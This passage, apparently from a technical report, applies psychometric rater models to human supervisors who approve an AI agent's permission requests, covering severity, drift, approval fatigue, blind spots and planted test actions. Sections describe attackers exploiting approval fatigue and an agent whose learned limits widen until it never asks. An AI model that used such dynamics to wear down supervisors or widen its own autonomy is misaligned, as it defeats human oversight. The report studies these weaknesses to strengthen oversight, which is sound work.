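Patz and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that the many-facet Rasch model treats every rating as separate evidence about the examinee, even when several raters have marked the same answer. Adding raters therefore makes the estimate of the examinee's ability appear more precise, without limit, although the examinee has answered no more questions.

Patz and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating 500 examinees who answered five questions, with three raters marking each answer. The many-facet model's 95% ranges contained the true difficulty for only two of the five questions, while the hierarchical model's contained all five. The most able examinee had a true ability of 6.0. The many-facet model put it between 2.0 and 3.8, and the hierarchical model between 1.9 and 6.1. The test favoured the hierarchical model, since Patz and colleagues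 had used it to generate the data, but the underlying point doesn't depend on the simulation.

Suppose a company wants to know the risk of package installs in general and has many supervisors review the same five. If the risk of individual installs varies with a standard deviation of 1, the average of five installs will typically differ from the average of all installs by about 1/√5 = 0.45. More supervisors can't reduce that error. A model that treats five answers from each of 50 supervisors as 250 independent samples of install risk will produce a standard error well below 0.45, and the company may set a limit with far too much confidence.

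John Michael Linacre, who developed the many-facet model, replies in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* that whether extra ratings add information about the person depends on the raters' intended role. Independent experts, each with their own view of the right rating, each add new information, just as another test question would. Extra ratings add nothing about the person if raters are "human scoring machines" who should all give the same rating. He concedes that real raters are usually somewhere in between, because organisations tell them both to use their expertise and to conform.

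Linacre also finds a flaw in the hierarchical model. It treats the steps between ratings as equal, and for a very lenient rater the most likely rating can lie above the top of the scale. According to Linacre, the model ignores such impossible ratings, which makes lenient raters look more lenient than they are.

His reply is convincing for estimating how risky supervisors consider one particular action, because every independent opinion adds information. It does not justify estimating the risk of a whole category from a handful of examples. To estimate the risk of installs as a category, the analyst can keep the Rasch formula and add a term for each individual install, drawn from a distribution around the average risk of installs. The standard error will then reflect the number of installs as well as the number of decisions.

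Agent supervisors' judgments may also be less independent than essay markers', because supervisors often rely on the agent's own description of what it is about to do. If the description leaves out that a package runs code during installation, ten approvals may all result from the same omission.

### Middle answers and strictness near the line

A permission is a cut-off, so a supervisor's behaviour near it matters more than their average behaviour. *Central tendency*, the common habit of overusing the middle of a scale, directly affects behaviour there. It can't occur with only two answers, but it can when "ask each time" is offered as a middle answer between permitting an action and forbidding it. Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of their rules. They may have judged most of the actions to be moderately risky, or they may have preferred not to commit themselves.

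Jin and Eckes, in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, use a model that multiplies the thresholds by a separate number ω for each rater. If ω is above 1, the thresholds move apart and the middle answers become more likely. If it is below 1, the rater favours the extremes. Consider two supervisors with a severity of 0 who judge package installs (r = −1), again with thresholds of −1 and +1:

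| Supervisor | Thresholds | Act unasked | Ask each time | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No central tendency (ω = 1) | −1, +1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Central tendency (ω = 2) | −2, +2 | 26% | 71% | 4% |

The second supervisor forbids fewer installs but also lets the agent make far fewer of them without asking. If the learned limit is the boundary between acting without asking and asking first, this supervisor's agent will have a tighter limit than the first supervisor's agent, even though the two supervisors are equally severe overall.

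The usual checks can easily miss central tendency, a supervisor's habit of giving the same middle answer to everything. Infit can fall below 1 because the answers vary so little, or rise above 1 if the actions differ greatly in risk, because the model then predicts more varied answers. In simulations and in data from a speaking test, Jin and Eckes found infit unsuitable for detecting central tendency. A negative correlation between the predicted answers and the residuals worked better, as did an unusually wide spread in the supervisor's own thresholds. The correlation is negative because the supervisor is too strict on low-risk actions and too lenient on high-risk ones.

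A supervisor's strictness can also vary from one line to another for other reasons. A supervisor might readily let an agent act unasked but be quick to forbid whatever seems doubtful. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a conference paper from April 2026, adds a separate severity for each rater at each threshold. In its simulations and essay data, these local differences affected who passed and who failed, and ignoring them also distorted the estimates of overall severity. An organisation using the estimates to set one particular limit should therefore ask supervisors about cases near that limit and estimate their severity there.

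### Choosing a model for the data available

More detailed models require more decisions. If the task risks are already known and the three kinds of action are equally common, the standard error of Ana's severity is about 0.33 after 60 decisions and 0.18 after 200. That is enough to distinguish her from Ben, but not from a colleague whose severity is +0.8. A useful estimate of her consistency would probably take several hundred decisions, including many about clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions, because borderline ones reveal little about how sharply she responds to risk.

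Hierarchical and signal detection models depend on several people judging the same actions. Uto and Ueno note that the number of ideal ratings to estimate grows with the number of cases, which makes the other estimates less accurate. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021), in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, note that such models also become numerically demanding. Zhou, in *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses*, found that a signal detection model recovered the true values very well when every rater judged every case, and reasonably well when each judged only a balanced subset.

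These results suggest a rough guide for yes-or-no permission decisions:

| Decisions available | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| One supervisor, any number | None that separates severity from risk |
| Two supervisors, with at least ten disagreements in the rarer direction | Hand calculation from the disagreements |
| Several supervisors with linked records and 60 to 200 decisions each | Many-facet Rasch model, with one risk for each kind of action |
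| The same, with several hundred decisions each across a wide range of risk | Generalized model with consistency |
| Several independent judgments on each of several hundred actions | Hierarchical or signal detection model |

At first, most organisations will have too little overlap to fit anything more detailed than the many-facet Rasch model. They can fit that model, read the decisions with the largest residuals, and try a more detailed model if those decisions show a pattern that severity can't explain. The more detailed model is worth keeping only if it also predicts decisions that the analyst held back from fitting.

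## Tracking a supervisor's drift

All of these models give a supervisor a single severity for the whole record. If Ana became more lenient halfway through the year, their estimate would be an average that fits neither half. A manager is most likely to notice drift as a falling denial rate, but the rate can also fall because the agent has started to propose safer actions. Even when the supervisor has changed, the cause may be fatigue, growing trust in the agent or a new policy.

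### Has the supervisor changed, or the work?

Suppose Ana's agent proposes only package installs and she denies half of them. Some months later, she denies 27% of its proposals. Her severity may have dropped from +1 to 0. Or she may be exactly as strict as before, while about 60% of the proposals are now documentation edits, of which she denies 12%:

0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 50% ≈ 27%

Counting each kind of action separately shows whether Ana has become more lenient or only the mix of actions has changed, because she would deny 27% of installs in the first case and 50% in the second. It can't distinguish leniency from a change in the installs. A new version of the agent might stick to well-known packages, so that the average risk of an install falls from −1 to −2. Ana's sum is then −2 + 1 = −1, which gives the same 27% denial rate as if she had become more lenient.

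Repeated anchor actions can separate these explanations. A fixed test install carries the same risk in June as in January, so if Ana denies it less often in June, she has changed.

| What has changed | Ana denies real installs | Ana denies anchor installs (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Her severity falls to 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Real installs become safer (r = −2) | 27% | 50% |
| Half of each (s = +0.5, r = −1.5) | 27% | 38% |

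Measuring the change well takes many anchors. If Ana denies 20 of 40 anchor installs in January and 11 of 40 in June, the estimated fall in severity is 0.97, but the 95% range runs from about 0 to 1.9. If she denied 50 of 100 in January and 27 of 100 in June, the range would be 0.4 to 1.6. Few supervisors would put up with that many tests every month, so an organisation will be slow to detect most individual drift.

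The anchors should also vary in risk. A tired supervisor's decisions may depend less on risk without becoming more lenient overall. If Ana's consistency fell from 1 to 0.5, she would still deny half of the installs, so anchors that were all installs would not reveal the change.

### Fatigue, trust or a new policy

If the anchors show that Ana has changed, the timing of the change can help identify the cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue* as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. If tiredness is the cause, her severity should fall during a working session and recover after a break, so it helps to compare anchors from the start and end of the same day.

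Trust in the agent grows over weeks and lasts from one day to the next. It should also apply mainly to that agent. If Ana approves test installs from her usual agent but refuses the same installs from an unfamiliar one, trust is the likelier explanation. Her leniency may then be justified, because an agent with a good record may have checked the package more carefully than its description shows.

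A new policy takes effect on a known date. It should affect every supervisor who has to follow it, and only the actions it covers.

A new interface can also change the denial rate. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action approved 40% of the out-of-scope actions in their permission prompts, while people who had first written their own rules approved 67%. The rules determined which actions led to a prompt, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of writing rules. Still, a company that introduces such rules shouldn't treat the next change in its denial rate as drift.

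To make these comparisons possible, the agent should record the time of each permission decision, the number of earlier requests in the session, and the versions of the agent, policy and interface in use.

### Models in which severity changes

The simplest way to include drift in the many-facet Rasch model is to give each supervisor a separate severity for each period t:

ln( P_ijt / (1 − P_ijt) ) = r_i + s_jt

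The model holds the task risk r_i of each kind of action constant over time. If the agent switches to safer packages, the model will wrongly attribute the change to the supervisor becoming more lenient. An analyst can avoid this by letting the risk of real installs vary from month to month while holding the risk of the anchors fixed.

Separate severities are noisy when each period contains few decisions. Uto therefore adds the assumption that drift is gradual:

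s_jt = s_j(t−1) + a random step with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_j

Each supervisor has their own σ_j, which is small for a steady supervisor and large for one who drifts a lot.

Suppose that last month's estimate of Ana's severity was 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and that this month she denied 11 of 35 installs. Taken alone, this month's decisions put her severity at ln(11/24) + 1 = 0.2, with a standard error of 0.36. How far the estimate moves depends on σ:

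| Ana's σ | Estimate for this month |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (very steady) | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 (drifts a lot) | 0.3 |

The model also estimates σ from the data, but with only a few periods, the analyst's initial assumption about σ affects the estimate. When Uto assumed that drift was very rare, the model smoothed out real changes, and when he assumed very little about drift, steady raters appeared to fluctuate.

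In simulations where every rater marked every examinee, the typical error in severity was 0.165 with the step assumption and 0.244 without it (one unit on Uto's scale is 1.7 in log-odds). With two raters per examinee, the errors were 0.277 and 0.401, so the assumption reduced the error by more when data was scarce. These simulations favoured the step model because Uto used it to generate the marks.

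He also tested it on real raters. Ten marked 134 student essays over four days, and five more marked them with instructions to behave in a particular way. Estimated severity rose from −1.19 to +0.32 for a rater told to become stricter each day, and fell from 0.73 to −0.03 for one told to become more lenient. Most of the ten ordinary raters hardly changed. Each rater received the essays in random order, so no day was likely to have much better essays than another. An agent's proposals don't arrive in random order, so anchors matter more for supervisors.

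The step model suits gradual drift. If a new policy makes Ana more lenient overnight, the model may spread the change over several periods, so the analyst should add a separate term that starts on the policy's date.

A newer model concerns the order in which a person judges things. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, allow a rater's sharpness to change over a sequence of ratings and allow each rating to depend on the item before it. For yes-or-no decisions about an agent's actions, these two effects amount to:

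ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a_j g_t ( r_i + s_j − ρ_j × (risk of the previous action − average risk) )

The term g_t is the average sharpness of all supervisors at position t in the sequence, and ρ_j is the effect of the previous action on supervisor j. If Ana's ρ were 0.25, she would deny 38% of installs that came right after a schema change and 62% of those that came right after a documentation edit, because an install seems less risky after a riskier action.

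Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to 100 people who each rated ten smells. Sharpness rose from 0.86 for the first smell to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell slightly. The raters were apparently still warming up, but ten smells are far fewer than the hundreds of prompts a supervisor may face. The previous smell had a large estimated effect on some raters, but even their 95% ranges included zero.

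The model can't show that Ana has become more lenient, because her general severity s_j stays fixed. It also can't show that she tires faster than Ben, because everyone shares the same g_t. Mignemi and colleagues found in preliminary simulations that estimating a separate trend for each rater would take a lot of data. Uto's model is the more useful of the two for most organisations.

### Evidence from people who supervise agents

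Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier 93%. The fall in denials from 7% to 3% is about 0.9 in log-odds, nearly as large as Ana's fall from +1 to 0. But a change in the users, the models behind Claude Code or the mix of commands could explain the fall in denials.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show how carefully they look for danger.

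Anthropic tested that more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

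If the same people had become more lenient, this would be a fall in severity of about 1.4. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Harder commands late in the session are a less likely explanation, since the block rate of Anthropic's automatic reviewer stayed flat. The testers also weren't protecting a project of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. The result is consistent with fatigue, but a better test would show each person dangerous commands at several random points.

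Comparing a supervisor's later decisions with their earlier ones can reveal drift, but it can't show that the earlier decisions were good. More than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

Tiredness doesn't always lead to leniency. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning, so the later readings produced more false alarms. Approving a permission prompt is usually the quickest way to get back to work, which may be why the evidence on permission prompts points towards leniency.

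Large declines within a single session may also be uncommon. Among 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images, Mou and colleagues found only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images can't explain the declines. Anchor actions rely on the same reasoning.

### When supervisors stop answering prompts

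Over longer periods, many supervisors change how they oversee an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more frequent, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

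Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for problems. It also suggests that some new users may be adjusting the product to their preferences, since the initial setting requires approval, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more intervention. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with.

Some people turn off approval prompts even though they don't trust the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

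These changes alter the record that an agent learns from. A session with automatic approval contains no denials, only overrides, so an agent that counted only denials would conclude that its supervisor had almost stopped objecting. The agent also shouldn't treat every interruption as a denial, so it needs to record why the supervisor stepped in. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

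### When the agent's own requests tire the supervisor

If answering requests causes fatigue, an agent that asks more often gets less careful answers. Emre Turan simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using the set of 125 agent actions that the three reviewer personas labelled. A program scores the risk of each action and either allows it or sends it to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many reviews they have already done:

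reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches one in five from the 65th onwards. The program lets dangerous actions through if it sends too few for review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones.

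| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data. He acknowledges that the assumption leads directly to his main result, that reviewing everything is less safe than reviewing somewhat less. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, and never takes a break. The simulation shows how such a loop could work, but an organisation can't use its percentages to decide how often an agent should ask.

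Attackers can exploit the same loop. In another simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the program sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind also anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

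An agent that learns from its supervisor's answers can also misjudge the supervisor's severity if it asks often. Suppose Ana's severity is +1 for the first 50 requests of the day and then falls by 1.4, the drop that the results of Anthropic's trial would suggest if fatigue explained them. If the agent asks her about 50 installs a day, she will deny half of them. If it asks about 150, she will deny about 30%, and the agent will estimate her severity at about +0.2.

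### What the agent ends up permitting

Suppose fatigue and growing trust together lower Ana's severity by 0.5 every week. Her agent updates its estimates weekly and acts without asking whenever the predicted chance of denial is below 15%.

| Week | Ana's severity | Chance she would deny an install | Chance she would deny a schema change | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
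| 1 | +1 | 50% | 88% | Documentation edits |
| 3 | 0 | 27% | 73% | Documentation edits |
| 5 | −1 | 12% | 50% | Documentation edits and installs |
| 7 | −2 | 5% | 27% | Documentation edits and installs |
| 9 | −3 | 2% | 12% | All three |

By week 9 the agent no longer asks Ana about any action, although none of the actions has become safer. It has predicted her answers accurately throughout, so an accuracy test would not reveal a problem.

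Learning more slowly delays this outcome. If Ana's severity fell to −1 by week 5 and stayed there, an agent that weighted all her past decisions on installs equally would keep asking about installs until week 28. But it would be just as slow to follow a legitimate change of policy.

Having fewer requests to answer might also restore Ana's attention. If her severity returned to +1 after week 5, she would refuse half of the installs, but the agent no longer asks about them. If it learns about each kind of action separately, it will never detect the change. A rater model can detect it from her other decisions, because it uses one severity for Ana across all kinds of action. Her denials of schema changes would rise from 50% to 88%, the model would raise its estimate of her severity, and the agent would start asking about installs again. By week 9 no requests remain, so the model can no longer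 detect such a change.

An agent could also consider the supervisor's current state when deciding whether to ask. Mou and colleagues built a system that either answers or defers to a human expert on tasks such as labelling images. The system learns how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and updates its estimate as it finds out whether recent answers were right. In tests with simulated experts based on three of the crowd workers whose accuracy had dropped, overall accuracy was about 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

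Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern over time. When the expert followed that pattern, withholding information about their recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. This information helped more when the expert had an unexpected lapse.

Applying this to permission decisions raises two difficulties. First, the images have known correct labels, whereas an agent usually can't tell whether Ana's latest approval was right, unless it was for an anchor action with an agreed answer. Second, when the expert becomes unreliable, Mou and colleagues' system relies more on its own judgment. An agent that did the same would give itself more autonomy whenever Ana was tired. It should instead postpone the action until she has rested or send the request to Ben.

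Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers, and they suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. Random audits can do this for Ana's agent if they continue after the agent has stopped asking about everything else. Mou and colleagues warn that records of a person's accuracy over time could also be used to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using the records only to decide when to defer.

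## Finding a supervisor's blind spots

A strict and steady supervisor can still approve most commands that pose one particular kind of danger. Suppose Ana's agent also proposes commands that would expose a password, for example by printing it in a log that the whole company can read. The task risk of these commands, estimated from other supervisors' decisions, is +1, the same as for schema changes, so Ana should deny 88% of them. But she doesn't recognise the danger and denies only 6 out of 30.

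| Kind of action | Decisions | Expected denials | Observed denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edit | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Package install | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Database schema change | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Command that exposes a password | 30 | 26 | 6 |

Fitting one severity to all 330 decisions, with the four task risks held fixed, gives about +0.6, so Ana still looks stricter than average. Her infit is 1.29 and her outfit 1.35, both within the common range of 0.5 to 1.5, because the 300 ordinary decisions outweigh the other 30.

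*Differential Rater Functioning* (Engelhard, 2008) reports on an essay marker in an American literature exam whose infit and outfit were an unremarkable 1.1. Yet the marker gave male students an average of 5.33, where the model predicted 4.56, and female students 4.83, where it predicted 5.13. Chance may explain part of the gap, because only nine of the essays came from male students and the marker was one of 18 whom the analysis flagged.

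People can also agree about one kind of harm and not about another. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, analysed five people's safety ratings of 100 conversations with an AI system. Each rater's infit was close to 1, but their agreement with each other was 0.62 for political affiliation and 0.03 for breaches of policy guidelines, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

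### A separate term for each kind of action

*Differential rater functioning* means that a rater's severity depends on what they are judging. The editorial *Rater effects* lists groups of examinees, scoring criteria and types of task as things it can depend on. To allow for it, an analyst adds a term to the Rasch model:

ln( P_ij / (1 − P_ij) ) = r_i + s_j + b_ij

The new term b_ij is zero if supervisor j denies actions of kind i as often as the supervisor's general severity predicts. A negative value means the supervisor denies them less often than predicted.

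According to Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*, the Facets program first estimates the ordinary terms, then holds them fixed and estimates b from the gap between observed and expected results. Ana denied 6 of the 30 password commands, so her observed log-odds of denial were ln(6/24) = −1.39. The predicted log-odds were +2, so b is −3.39, with a standard error of 0.46. Her effective severity for these commands is 1 − 3.39 = −2.4, which makes her more lenient than Ben.

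A common shortcut is to divide the gap in denials by the sum of P(1 − P). Here that gives −20.4 / 3.15 = −6.5, nearly twice the right answer. Winsteps gives this shortcut only as a first approximation, and it works well only when b is small.

The password commands should also be left out of the first step. If Ana's approvals of these commands are used to estimate her severity and the commands' risk, both estimates fall and hide part of her blind spot.

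With only two supervisors, the model can't identify which one is unusual. Suppose Ben denies half of the password commands, as expected. The commands' risk may be +1, with a b of −3.4 for Ana, or it may be −2.4, with a b of +3.4 for Ben, who would then be overreacting. Both explanations fit the decisions equally well. A third supervisor helps, but someone still has to read the commands and ask Ana about them, because she may know that the passwords belong to a test system.

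### How many decisions, and how many tests

According to Winsteps' *DIF*, a guide to the equivalent check on test questions, results from fewer than 30 answers per group depend too much on individual quirks. The guide suggests a formal test of a yes-or-no question may need about 1,000 answers per group. As a rule of thumb, a difference deserves attention if it exceeds both 0.5 in log-odds and twice its standard error.

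The number of decisions needed to detect a supervisor's blind spot depends on how often they should deny the action. A b of 0.5 is twice its standard error after 64 decisions if the expected denial rate is 50%, but only after about 150 if the rate is 88%. Large blind spots show up after far fewer decisions. If Ana should deny 88% of some kind of command and has no blind spot for it, the chance that she denies at most one of the first five is about 1 in 1,100.

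That is strong evidence if the analyst was already checking that kind of command, but weaker if the analyst picked it out as the most extreme of many results. Ten supervisors and 20 kinds of action give 200 terms. If each term had the same 1 in 1,100 chance of a result this extreme, the chance of finding at least one would be about one in six. With the usual 5% test, about ten terms would look significant even if no supervisor had a blind spot.

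The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 200 tests, an estimate must be about 3.7 times its standard error instead of twice. Ana's blind spot would still be flagged easily, but a moderate one might be missed. *Beg to DIFfer* (2025) warns that the correction is too cautious when the groups overlap, as "exposes a password" and "writes to a log" would. Missing a blind spot may do far more harm than investigating a false alarm, so it is better to list everything the 5% test flags and collect new decisions on each item. A second 5% test on those decisions would flag only about one in 20 of the false alarms again.

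A long list of significant results is not always due to chance. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine AI models rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 had a statistically significant term. Chance alone would produce about nine, even at 10%, the loosest threshold the paper marked.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

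Like the signal detection models, the Dawid-Skene model separates two mistakes that severity combines: approving a dangerous action (a miss) and denying a safe one (a false alarm). In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers, as can happen in their example of patient records.

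Suppose Ana, Ben and a third supervisor each judge the same 1,000 actions. The method works as follows:

1. Give each action a starting probability of being dangerous, equal to the share of supervisors who denied it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate how often each supervisor misses dangerous actions and denies safe ones. An action with a probability of 1/3 counts as a third of a dangerous action and two thirds of a safe one.
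3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability for each action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Who denied the action | Number of actions | Starting probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 88 | 100% | 99% |
| Ana and Ben | 32 | 67% | 65% |
| Ana and the third supervisor | 80 | 67% | 71% |
| Ben and the third supervisor | 12 | 67% | 76% |
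| Ana only | 220 | 33% | 6% |
| Ben only | 28 | 33% | 8% |
| The third supervisor only | 60 | 33% | 10% |
| Nobody | 480 | 0% | 0.3% |

In the first round, step 2 puts the share of dangerous actions at 27% and gives these error rates:

| Supervisor | Misses, first round | Misses, final | False alarms, first round | False alarms, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14% | 9% | 25% | 30% |
| Ben | 54% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
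| Third supervisor | 38% | 19% | 10% | 10% |

Step 3 calculates how likely each pattern of answers would be for a dangerous action and for a safe one. For the actions that only Ana denied, the figures are 0.27 × 0.86 × 0.54 × 0.38 ≈ 0.05 for dangerous and 0.73 × 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.16 for safe. The probability of danger falls from 33% to 23%, and later rounds lower it to 6%. Ana denies so many safe actions that her denial alone is weak evidence of danger.

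The method needs at least three supervisors, because the answers of two aren't enough to determine all the error rates. An analyst would look for blind spots by applying the method separately to each kind of action.

### When every supervisor misses the same danger

The calculation multiplies the supervisors' error rates together, which assumes that when one supervisor misses a dangerous action, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it. A shared blind spot violates that assumption. Suppose 20 of the 480 actions that everyone approved would have exposed a password, and none of the three supervisors knew how to recognise this. The method can't distinguish these 20 from the harmless actions everyone approved, so it gives each one a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. It estimates that Ana misses 9% of dangerous actions, when the true figure is about 18%.

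Adding colleagues with the same blind spot makes the estimate worse, because each further approval lowers the estimated danger. Even a supervisor who spots the problem may not help. If the third supervisor, a security engineer, is the only one to deny a command, the method estimates the danger at 10% and treats the denial mostly as a false alarm.

There is good evidence of shared errors among AI models that judge other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

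effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the ten main judges, ρ was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Human supervisors may be more or less alike than these models, but people with the same training have obvious reasons to make the same mistakes.

Ignoring such correlations also distorts estimates of how accurate medical tests are. But the simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. By analogy, the Dawid-Skene model is better than assuming that Ana is always right, as long as nobody treats unanimous approval as proof of safety.

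Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, used the Dawid-Skene model to find an agent's blind spots. For example, a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances can't tell a road with an ambulance from one without, so it needs to learn where to ask for help. Feedback on such situations is noisy because scenes that look the same to the agent are sometimes safe and sometimes not. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the model to combine the conflicting feedback into one label for each situation, then trained a classifier to predict blind spots elsewhere.

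The method was tested on two simple games with simulated overseers. With a lenient overseer in one game, feedback given as corrections scored 0.64 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy. Feedback given as demonstrations scored at most 0.21, because an expert who plays well rarely gets close to the dangers. In the other game, asking for help in the 14% of situations that the classifier flagged raised the average score from −316 to −125, though asking every time gave about +13. The simulated overseers always knew the best action, but the method will label a danger safe if the overseer doesn't recognise it.

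More recent work allows for mistakes that reviewers share. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods which assume independent judgments can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when reviewers share a lasting bias. After each approval, their system considers both the possibility that the label is right and the possibility that the reviewers share a bias towards it. If another review would probably give the same answer in both cases, it can't distinguish between them, so the system may request a fresh label or an arbitrator instead. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this cut the expected cost of errors and reviews by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. But the system needs initial figures for how the bias affects reviewers' answers, which an organisation can't get from its supervisors'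 agreement alone.

### Planting actions with a known answer

One outside source of information is a *planted test action*, an anchor action that the organisation already knows is dangerous. For example, a security engineer might write a command that prints a fake password to a shared log and add it to the agent's real requests. If Ana, Ben and their colleague all approve it, they either share a blind spot or weren't paying attention. Repeating the test early in the day, when they are likely to be more alert, helps distinguish between the two.

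A supervisor who catches all 20 of 20 planted actions could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − m)^20, which is 5% when m is about 14%.

| Planted actions | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
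| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

If Ana's agent proposes 300 such commands a year, 42 would get through at a 14% miss rate. The limit also applies only to the kind of danger tested. If 20 planted actions are spread over ten kinds, there are two of each, and a supervisor who catches both could still miss 78% of that kind. It is therefore better to concentrate the tests on the few kinds of action that could do the most damage.

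### Incidents and outsiders

Planted tests cover only the dangers that their author has thought of. Incident records can reveal others. After a leak, the organisation can look up who approved the command that caused it and how they judged similar commands. It can also search for harm that nobody has reported, for instance by scanning old logs for passwords. But by the time either method finds a danger, the damage may already have happened.

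A reviewer with different expertise can find the danger earlier. Suppose a security engineer examines a random 60 of the 480 actions that all three colleagues approved. If 20 of the 480 are dangerous and the engineer recognises them on sight, the engineer has a 93% chance of finding at least one. The engineer should judge the actions without knowing about the earlier approvals.

Someone from another team or company may have the same blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading AI models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers, and planted actions can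 serve as that set for supervisors.

Comparing a group with outsiders can also expose a habit that the whole group shares. Sachdeva and Boudol placed their nine AI models on a scale built from human ratings, and all nine applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted. If they had compared the models only with one another, this shared tendency would have looked like a property of the question. When the outsiders differ from the group, somebody still has to decide which side is right.

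### Do planted tests change how supervisors behave?

Supervisors who know about the tests may become more careful, which helps if the change lasts and extends to real requests. But they may only become more suspicious. If the tests made Ben as cautious as Ana in the earlier signal detection example, he would catch 88% of the planted dangers instead of 50%, but he would also refuse half of the safe actions instead of 12%. The organisation should plant harmless lookalikes as well, such as a command that prints a username instead of a password.

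Frequent tests can also distort the measurements. If one request in ten is a planted danger, supervisors learn to expect danger, and their results may not carry over to work where it occurs once in a thousand requests. They may also learn to recognise the tests, particularly if the wording repeats, which would improve their scores without lowering their real miss rate.

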